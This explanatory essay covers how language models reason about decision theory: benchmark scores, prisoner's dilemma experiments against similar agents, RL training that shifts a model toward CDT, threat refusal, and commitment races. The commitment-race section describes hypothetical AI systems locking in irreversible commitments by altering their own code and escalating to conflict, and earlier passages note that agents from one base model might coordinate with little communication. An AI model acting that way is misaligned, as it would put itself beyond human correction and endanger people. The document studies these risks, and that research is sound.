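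## What language models do when the other player is like them

Researchers measure language models' stated views on decision theory by asking them about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. They measure the models' choices by having each model play games against agents that resemble it.

### Skill and attitude

The main set of questions is DTBench, which Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others first published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. For example, a model may have to work out what CDT recommends in some situation, which it can do whether or not it agrees with CDT. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answers, so testers record how often the model picks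 the answer that EDT recommends.

Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions. A perfect or near-perfect score should be possible because a second expert checked every answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names Cooper as that expert.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models better at these problems also lean more towards EDT. Anthropic found the same trend when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, reporting that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT" in a passage quoted by Kundu and colleagues. Anthropic's stated reason for the test, reproduced in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is that models disposed towards EDT might cooperate with each other without interacting directly. This could be useful, but it could also increase some risks.

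*Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Claude Mythos, a stronger model than Opus 4.7, got nearly all the capability questions right but was far from choosing every EDT answer. The trend therefore doesn't show that a skilled enough model will always choose the EDT answer. The trend may exist because better reasoners find the arguments against CDT convincing, or because newer models have learned from more text by people who reject CDT.

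The attitude score can't distinguish EDT from FDT either. In the discussion below *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the DTBench team says the two theories almost always agree on these questions. The set contains very few problems like the smoking lesion and only a few like XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT.

Cooper looked at the questions where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. She set aside 16 that also test something other than decision theory. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but a model could answer "no" without favouring CDT.

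That left 17 questions. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so Opus 4.7 departed from both. An updateless theory would differ from ordinary EDT on only two. Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't seem to be a consistent follower of FDT whose answers merely resemble EDT's.

Newer models name functional decision theory (FDT) when someone asks which decision theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. Fable 5 often added that it prefers LessWrong-style decision theories more generally.

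An informal test, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found a pattern that fits this answer. The models it covers take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as TDT and FDT recommend, but an EDT agent who accepts the tickle defence would do the same. The models also give heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. If they also counted both ticket purchases, they would overpay in the bets that Armstrong describes.

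The author calls the test an exploration and says that a proper one would need thousands of runs per model. The models also may not understand why smoking is acceptable. One of Cooper's 13 questions has the same structure as a smoking lesion problem in which both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the answer that corresponds to not smoking. A model may know the usual answer to a famous puzzle but fail to apply the same reasoning to an unfamiliar story.

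### Playing against an agent with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues had nine models each play a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt told the model to maximize its own points and gave it a similarity score, a number for how alike its decisions and the other agent's are. The model then reasoned in writing and stated how likely it was to choose each action.

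The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In another condition, the researchers told the models that a score existed but was unavailable, and in another they didn't mention similarity at all. They collected ten answers from each model in each condition.

Their first prompt described the model as "X% similar" to its opponent. In some answers, the model interpreted this as similarity in style or values. In others, it interpreted the figure as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or the chance that both players drew from the same distribution of answers. The final wording defines the score as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It also specifies that each agent is independently trying to maximize its own points and that the other agent sees the same information.

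| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then drops to zero |
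| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two actions | Mixes them throughout and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Since they defect when nobody mentions similarity, general kindness doesn't explain their cooperation. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said that the score was unavailable, so the suggestion that someone had compared the players was enough to make them cooperate.

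Ten answers per condition can reveal large effects but not small ones. If a model cooperates in seven of ten answers, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. If it defects in all ten, its true rate of cooperation could still be as high as 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5's drop in cooperation from 70% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance because the drop is so large, but the exact score at which another model switches is uncertain.

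### What the models write before they choose

Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model in every condition. Concern for the total payoff of both players was mostly absent. Hofstadter-style reasoning, that similar players are likely to choose alike, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

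Many answers treat the score as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. They then have to assume something about a player who doesn't. Most assume that such a player defects. In one answer, Qwen faced a score of 40% and calculated:

EU(cooperate) = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

EU(defect) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0

The model defected and noted that cooperating becomes better when the score is above 50%, which is also the threshold that the similarity equilibrium gives for these payoffs. A few answers are instead based on the assumption that a player who doesn't match does the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, where p is the score, so the threshold is 75%. A model that starts to cooperate at 60% and one that starts at 80% may therefore both be calculating correctly from different assumptions.

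When the score was exactly 50%, Kimi found in two answers that cooperating and defecting were equally good. It cooperated in one because mutual cooperation was attainable, and defected in the other because defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

When GPT-5.4 mini is told that the other player is 100% similar, it reasons that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and concludes that both will defect because both reason the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the same argument at 100% similarity, but at 80% it sometimes calculates a higher expected payoff for cooperating (1.6) than for defecting (1.4).

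GPT-5.4 mini uses the players' similarity to predict the other's choice only after it has settled on its own. It correctly predicts that a copy of it will defect, but it doesn't compare that result with what would happen if both cooperated. Lewis could accept this argument, while a follower of EDT or TDT would say that it leaves out the comparison that matters.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not fully explain the model's choice, because a model can lean towards an action and then write an argument for it. Changing the game and observing what the model chooses is a better check.

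### Changes to payoffs, wording and the number of players

Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made no real difference. Raising the benefit from the other player's cooperation did, as the calculations above predict. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what each player receives if the other cooperates, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20%, and a larger bonus lowered it to about 10%. With these bonuses, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%, while GPT-5.4 mini still defected.

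Gemini also came closer to the prediction when it reasoned for longer. At its highest reasoning setting, its choices changed abruptly at about 50%, while at low effort they changed over several steps. This suggests that the calculation in its answers affects its choices.

A model that follows any of the theories should choose the same way whether the score is worded as "30% different" or "70% similar". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before when the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected.

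Adding a third player made cooperation much rarer. In the public goods game, where the pool multiplies contributions by 1.5, Gemini still contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time at any score, and Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing. The similarity equilibrium has a threshold of 50% in this game, as in the two-player game, so it doesn't explain why most of the models became more reluctant.

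Kundu and colleagues also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Going straight gains a driver 1 point if the other swerves, but both lose 10 if neither does. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. With almost any score, they swerved more often, usually every time. Always swerving is not a similarity equilibrium when the score is below 100%, because a driver could gain by going straight with a small enough probability.

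At a score of 0%, however, Gemma always went straight, and Gemini did so 30% of the time. One rationale was that a completely different player wouldn't choose the same action, so going straight was safe. On this reading, 0% means that the players choose opposite actions, whereas in the similarity equilibrium it means their choices are independent.

In a stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Most models hunted the stag even without a score, so high scores could raise the rate only a little. Low scores made them less willing to take the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted the stag less often at every score below 80% than it did without a score.

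### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is relevant to the choice at hand. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests. Some were relevant, such as a set of Newcomb-like problems or earlier prisoner's dilemmas. Others measured personality or everyday interests, and two compared random die rolls or coin tosses.

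The source of the score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated scores from dice and coins as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to other scores. Kundu and colleagues compare this to evidence that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

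Naming a source also removed the strange drop in Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation at high scores. Its cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upward. So its behaviour in the basic experiment reflects that prompt rather than a settled rule for dealing with copies.

The researchers then computed real scores for pairs drawn from five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. They computed one set of scores with a formula that usually measures how often the models' answers agree, and another by asking each model to judge its partner's answers and explanations. The models then played each other with these scores. The average payoff would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

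| Test behind the score | Average payoff, score from the formula | Average payoff, score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often disagreed on the expert questions, so the formula gave low scores and nearly all of them defected. But when they read each other's explanations, they judged themselves much more alike, and cooperation returned. They may have been responding to a shared style of explanation that had little to do with how the partner would play.

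An average payoff may not show which player benefits. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models, defected at every score in the basic experiment. If a partner cooperates with it because of a high score, the partner gets 0 and GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. For this pair, frequent agreement about moral choices or personality is no evidence that the two will make the same choice in the game.

### Shared reasoning and shared identity

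A score combines several reasons why two agents might choose alike. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) uses more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate two of these reasons: whether the other player is the same model and whether it will reason the same way. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy whose choices would match. Their apparent loyalty to copies thus came from expecting them to follow the same policy, not from shared identity.

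TDT predicts this pattern if the stranger's choices match the model's because both run the same computation, and EDT predicts it whatever the reason for the match. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that models favour their own kind for its own sake.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. Some families may associate the word with the Nash equilibrium and others with the best joint result. Using 5 to 10 trial scenarios, they could predict about half of the variation in a model's later behaviour on average, and 70% in the best case. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a model from a short test, without assuming that it follows any theory.

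Outside the laboratory, agents will rarely be told reliably how alike they are. In *A Game Theory for Foundation Models* (2026), Meulemans and others study agents that have to infer their similarity. As Kundu and colleagues describe the design, language models see a history of interactions before they make a final decision. This work follows from Meulemans and colleagues' earlier theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such inference might let many agents built on one base model coordinate with very little communication.

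Showing a model its partner's history makes the test more realistic but the results harder to interpret. A model that cooperates after seeing its partner cooperate may be reasoning from their similarity or returning a favour. A tester could separate these explanations by showing the model one history in which the partner was generous but reasoned differently from the model, and another in which the partner was selfish but reasoned the same way as the model.

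Being alike is a disadvantage when players need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models against copies of themselves in many kinds of game. Two copies did well when they had to match, as in a stag hunt, because they tended to settle on the same obvious action. When they had to differ, they often made the same choice, and several locally run models got sharply negative scores. The copies had no labels to break the tie, so even UDT 1.1 could only have prescribed choosing at random.

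Success in simple games also didn't carry over well to harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 14B did well in nearly every kind of two-action game, but in only one kind of three-action game. No model did consistently well both with one partner and in a larger team. If these models had a general method for reasoning about copies, adding a third action or a third player should have mattered less.

### Training a model to defect against its copies

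*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tests whether training can change a model's decision theory. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1.

For each of 32 prompts, the model produced 16 answers. The experimenters graded every answer by how many points its action would earn on average against the others in its group, and then reinforced those that did better than the group's average. If a share c of the others cooperates, the grades are:

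Cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

Defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so training makes it more common, even though the average payoff is 1 when every answer is to cooperate and 0 when every answer is to defect. The theorem of Bell and colleagues suggests this outcome for copies that draw their answers separately.

The 70 steps of training changed Kimi's answers to questions about decision theory as well as its play in the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from the EDT side to the CDT side, and only two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

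But mentioning a community in nearly the same question was enough to reverse the trained model's new view. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it still answered "no" all 20 times. In its written reasoning, it came to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

The experiment counts against the idea that capable models will reach the same decision theory regardless of their training. It shows only that training can influence which theory a model reaches, since companies are unlikely to train models on games exactly like these. More ordinary training with several agents might have a weaker effect in the same direction, and a developer could also deliberately train a model towards another theory.

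### A test that could separate the theories

Most of these experiments can distinguish CDT from its rivals but not the rivals from each other, because EDT, TDT and UDT usually recommend the same choice in them. Even the distinction from CDT is uncertain, because a model may recognize the puzzle and give the answer it expects the tester to want.

Before its training, Kimi read a prompt about two vendors setting prices and immediately identified a prisoner's dilemma. It first argued for defection, then brought in Newcomb's problem and Hofstadter's superrationality. It then remarked that many similar puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". It cooperated, partly because it had guessed at the question's purpose.

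Behaviour in such games can also depend on details that no decision theory treats as relevant. *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas varies with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Kundu and colleagues found no such effect of payoff size, but they didn't test payoffs that small.

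A better test would use several games with different patterns of recommendations. The first could be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against a copy with the same prompt, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The second game would keep those payoffs but replace the copy with a simple device. Suppose a developer has released two versions of a model, one of which cooperates more than the other, and neither can tell which version it is. The device reads the version number from a file, then cooperates with the more cooperative version and defects against the other. It never runs the model or forecasts its reasoning, yet in past games its move matched the model's 90% of the time. If the model's choice is still evidence about its version, EDT recommends cooperating, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.2. TDT recommends defecting, for the same reason it recommends chewing the gum.

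The tickle defence could spoil this comparison, because a model that notices its own leaning may already have the evidence about its version. The tester should therefore ask the model how likely the device is to cooperate if the model cooperates and if the model defects. EDT favours cooperation only if the first probability is more than 50 percentage points higher than the second. Answers with a smaller gap can't separate EDT from TDT.

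A third game would test for updatelessness without a predictor. A fair coin picks one of two copies, which can give up 1 point so that the other receives 5. Once a copy knows that the coin picked it, giving up the point only lowers its own score. But before the toss, a shared policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points to each copy. A kind model might also give up the point, so to tell the two apart, a fourth game would replace the other copy with an agent that never gives when the coin picks it.

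| Game | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma against the version-reading device | Defects | Cooperates, if its choice is still evidence | Defects | Defects |
| Coin picks one copy to pay | Keeps the point | Keeps the point | Keeps the point | Pays |
| Coin picks the model, and the other agent never pays | Keeps the point | Keeps the point | Keeps the point | Keeps the point |

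The tester would need many more than ten answers, because reliably telling a cooperation rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 answers in each game. The stories should also be new and varied, with several languages and different payoffs. In some of them, the model should do real tasks. Kundu and colleagues warn that publishing such experiments may make later ones less valid, because future models may learn about the published ones.

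The tester could ask the same model, in separate sessions, which theory it accepts. If the model names FDT every time but keeps its point in the third game, it isn't acting on the view it states. The DTBench team is considering more questions that separate EDT from updateless theories. These would help test stated views, but choices would still need a separate test, and a model's choices may not fit any column of the table.

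## Refusing threats and racing to commit

Games against copies test whether a model cooperates, but UDT is also supposed to make an agent refuse threats from anyone who can predict its answer. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so she gains only if her victim gives in. If she predicts a refusal, she has no reason to make the threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a case much like the blackmail over the stolen code. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay.

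CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, so the blackmailer starts it. An FDT agent refuses, for the same reason that she takes only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly therefore never blackmails her.

A less accurate blackmailer will sometimes threaten a refuser by mistake. The refuser then loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000, because she follows the policy that looked best by her prior. Whether refusing is the best policy depends on how often such mistakes happen. If the blackmailer threatens 0.09% of refusers, they lose $900 each on average, which is less than the $1,000 someone who always pays would lose. At 0.11% they lose $1,100 on average, so an FDT agent would pay.

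### When refusing pays

The general condition compares two average losses. Refusing is the better policy when:

r × H < y × C

- r is the chance that someone threatens an agent who would refuse.
- H is the harm if the threatener carries out the threat.
- y is the chance that someone threatens an agent who would yield.
- C is the price of yielding.

Suppose a threat does 100 units of harm if carried out, yielding to it loses 10, and yielders are threatened half the time. A yielder then loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so refusing is better only if refusers are threatened less than 5% of the time.

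| Chance that a refuser faces a threat | Refuser's average loss | Yielder's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 2% | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 |

In this example, a reputation for refusing has to discourage more than nine in ten threats.

We can also work out how accurate the threatener has to be. Suppose she has an opportunity to threaten the agent with probability m, predicts the agent's answer correctly with probability a, and threatens only people she expects to yield. Then y is m × a, and r is m × (1 − a). The m cancels out, so refusing is better when:

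a > H / (H + C)

With a harm of 100 and a price of 10, her predictions must be right more than 91% of the time. With a harm of $1,000,000 and a price of $1,000, they must be right more than 99.9% of the time. An accuracy of 50.05% was enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there gives up a small sum for a chance at a large one. The threshold is higher here because she risks a large loss to avoid a small one.

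If the threatener ignores how the agent would respond, r and y are equal, and the agent should yield whenever the threatened harm is greater than the loss from yielding. For example, a driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because a policy of refusing to swerve doesn't make boulders less likely to fall.

CDT can also recommend refusing. A shopkeeper who pays one extortionist may attract others, so refusing can prevent later threats. UDT differs from CDT when refusing has no such benefit, such as when the threatener will never return and nobody else will find out.

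### Threats and warnings

Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker problem, distinguished warnings from threats in 1984. Suppose someone says she will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for her, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. A bank gives a warning when it says it will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage. It would rather have the house than an unpaid debt, so you will lose the house if you refuse to pay.

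Parfit also imagined a case in which refusing a real threat ends badly. You and I share an island, and you have a bomb that could destroy it. You force me to work for you by threatening to set it off. I make myself into someone who always ignores threats. You can see this, so you stop. Then one day you forget this about me and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, so you set off the bomb and we both die.

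Parfit concluded that it was rational for me to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one. A defender of UDT would reply that I couldn't have had the protection without running this risk. As with the hitchhiker, they disagree about which act to call rational, but they can agree that the policy was worth adopting if you were unlikely to forget.

A threatener can try to get around a policy of refusal by becoming more like the boulder, binding herself to carry out her threat whatever the victim does. Refusing then seems to achieve nothing. Supporters of refusal answer that a victim should swerve for natural boulders but not for people who turned themselves into boulders to make her swerve. To follow this rule, the victim must know why the threatener is inflexible. The threatener can also reason the same way and ignore the victim's policy because yielding to it would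 encourage refusals.

### The race to bind oneself first

When each side can gain by becoming inflexible before the other does, the result is a commitment race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems might get caught in one. His simplest example is the game of chicken, to which we can give these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
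|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| You go straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The race develops as follows:

1. If one driver can see that the other has thrown away her steering wheel, he does best to swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 100.
2. A driver who throws away her wheel before he does therefore gets 5.
3. Both drivers know this, so each wants to be first.
4. If a driver stops to think about whether this is wise, she may find that the other has already done it. Each therefore has a reason to act before thinking.
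5. If both throw away their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, however the threat came about.

Whether a driver gains by binding herself first depends on the chance, q, that the other driver is binding himself at the same moment. If she binds herself, she expects 5 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 5 − 105q. Suppose that when she waits, she swerves if he has bound himself, and otherwise they toss a coin to decide who goes straight. The coin toss is worth 2 to each driver on average, so she expects 2 × (1 − q) − 1 × q, or 2 − 3q, from waiting. Binding herself is better only if q is below about 2.9%.

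Two drivers who each put the chance at 2% will therefore both throw away their wheels and crash. Exact copies that follow TDT avoid this mistake because they ignore outcomes in which only one of them commits. The danger is greatest for agents who are unlike each other, or who don't realize how alike they are.

An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if the other agent takes its commitment into account when deciding what to do, even if the commitment comes later in time. An agent that can predict its opponent may therefore be at a disadvantage. If a crude program demands most of the money regardless of what the other agent might do, a more intelligent agent that foresees the demand and accepts the rest will get the smaller share.

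### Why becoming updateless is many commitments at once

Becoming updateless is a much broader commitment than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, which fixes only one choice. The beliefs an agent holds when it becomes updateless determine how it will respond to every threat, offer and demand it might ever receive, most of which it hasn't thought about yet. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, which may be before they understand what they are committing to.

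Becoming updateless also doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse threats. If the agent already believes that others have committed to punishing refusers, giving in may be the best policy by its own beliefs.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying. That solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

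For example, suppose that two AIs have 100 units of computing power to divide, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The first AI can use all 100 units, but the second has no use for more than 50. The two solutions are:

| Rule | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first AI commits to Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they demand a total of 116.7 units. Each believes it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is a bully. In Kokotajlo's story they end up in all-out war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

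Kokotajlo doesn't think such disasters are the default outcome. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, and AI systems might be equally restrained. But he points out that an AI could make a commitment irreversible by altering its own code, and could prove to others that it had. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person. He adds that people do make brutal threats where there is no government to stop them.

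Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in countries where the police can suppress it. A society of AI systems might likewise protect its members from threats without each of them having to refuse, but that protection would have to exist before the race to commit began.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Dai's doubt

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and otherwise get nothing. If he thinks an even split is fair but the other player insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. She would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so she would do better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help her, because he responds to the demand the same way whenever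 she makes it.

| Other player demands | Chance that he agrees | Her average | His average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $8 | Just under 63% | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

This policy loses much less than refusing every unfair offer. In the game of chicken above, a driver who meets someone without a steering wheel could swerve 97% of the time. The other driver would then average 1.85, less than the 2 she could have had by agreeing to a coin toss. The policy also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. If the second AI thinks 50 units are fair and the first demands 66.7, the second can agree just under 75% of the time, so they lose about a quarter of their deals rather than all of them.

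But this works only if the other player responds to these incentives. If she committed herself without considering how he would reply, his occasional refusals cost them both money without deterring anyone. She could also use his method against him. If she sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share, she can punish him for insisting on $5, just enough to make insisting unprofitable. Each is then trying to change the other's behaviour, and the payoffs don't determine which of them should adapt.

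Dai doubted that Yudkowsky's answer could be extended to other cases. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the real solution might be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

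Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have. His example shows that a player can respond sensibly to a commitment without simply giving in, but not that independently designed agents would all respond this way or agree closely enough about fairness for it to work well.

### A delay before commitments bind

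Some proposed remedies would change the commitments instead of the agents. An agent could add exceptions, such as "I will punish this demand unless I learn something that would have changed my mind". But it would still have to choose the exceptions, and an agent that tends to give in might make one for anybody who threatens it. An agent could also refuse to find out what others have committed to. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver could wear a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by removing his steering wheel and showing her. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither can see when to swerve.

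A more detailed proposal would make every commitment wait before it becomes binding. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which would record the time of each one. The rules are roughly these:

1. Each commitment stays provisional for a fixed period, during which its maker can cancel it.
2. Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment, and reveals it afterwards.
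3. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so its maker has a reason to keep the decision secret.
4. A later commitment can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but not the other way round.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken with a delay of one minute and will collide in three minutes. One second in, Alice commits to going straight. Bob doesn't notice and makes the same commitment a second later. In the ordinary game, they would now be certain to crash. Under these rules, Bob learns that he committed second and submits the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I cancel mine". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves.

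Agents still race to register first, but losing the race is no longer disastrous. The delay also gives them time to discover that two commitments conflict, which may not be obvious in complicated cases. However, Bob could still keep his commitment in the hope of frightening Alice, and agents could make binding commitments outside the system. The proposal works only if nearly everyone uses the register and distrusts commitments made elsewhere. It also needs a shared clock, so it can't help agents who never communicate and only predict each other's decisions.

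### People who try to follow the rule

People can't rewrite their own code, which makes their commitments less reliable but also less dangerous. Kokotajlo writes that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He also describes a board game in which a friend told him, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." Kokotajlo made the move anyway. The stakes were low, and players in his circle treat such threats as part of the fun.

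People have also applied the rule to international politics. During the 2026 war with Iran, the post *Iran and FDT* argued that Iran comes closer than any other real state to following FDT's advice never to give in to threats, with very bad results. Decades of sanctions and bombing have devastated its economy, and many of its richest and most skilled citizens have left.

The post gives several reasons why refusal has failed to protect Iran. American governments change every four or eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will back down, so Iran's past refusals deter less than the theory assumes. Iran's leaders also refuse because the revolution's ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup make it politically dangerous to be seen to submit, not because they chose refusal as a policy. And Iran's opponents have real interests in its nuclear programme and its allies in the region,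 so they are not simply blackmailers. When both sides have something to trade, a compromise may be better for both than continued refusal.

A reply to the post objected that FDT doesn't say never to give in to threats. According to the reply, FDT recommends refusal only against opponents who can simulate you well and who act on the result, a condition that "almost never applies". The reply traced the absolute rule to Yudkowsky's fictional work *planecrash*, in which the characters use a different decision theory that the story never fully explains.

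The reply is right about the formula. If an FDT agent deciding for Iran thought Washington would threaten just as often whatever Iran's policy was, it would concede whenever the punishment was worse than conceding. But a rough forecast by the opponent, rather than a detailed simulation, is enough to justify refusing if the harm from the punishment is small compared with the loss from conceding. By the calculation above, when the two are equal, the forecast needs an accuracy of just over 50%.

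The post and the reply therefore largely agree about Iran but disagree about what FDT recommends. Iran's history can't settle how well FDT works, because Iran's leaders weren't following the theory. The post also claims that Iran would be decades ahead if it had hired lobbyists and avoided seeming threatening while it built up its power. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

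### The group the press calls the Zizians

Some commentators say that a version of this reasoning contributed to violence by a small group in the United States. They say members believed that a person must never yield to coercion, because yielding once means yielding everywhere that the same decision is made. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reports that outsiders call the group "Zizians" after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader, and that its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. That list doesn't include a decision theory, so the link to decision theory remains an interpretation of the group's motives.

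WHYY reports that investigators have linked the group to six deaths. A member died during an attack on a California landlord in 2022, and the landlord was killed in January 2025. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania in December 2022. Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont on January 20, 2025. In February 2026, seven members were in jail awaiting trial.

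The prosecutions have moved slowly, and the charges are not findings of guilt:

- **Vermont:** Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that a hearing on September 28 was the first in more than a year. The judge set another for November 23.
- **California:** Prosecutors have charged two members over the 2022 attack and a third with the landlord's murder. As of February 2026, none of them had stood trial. A lawyer for one of the two said that his client was not guilty and that the court had suspended proceedings to assess the client's competency.
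- **Pennsylvania:** Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported in June 2026 that prosecutors had charged Zajko over her parents' deaths. She had earlier denied any role.
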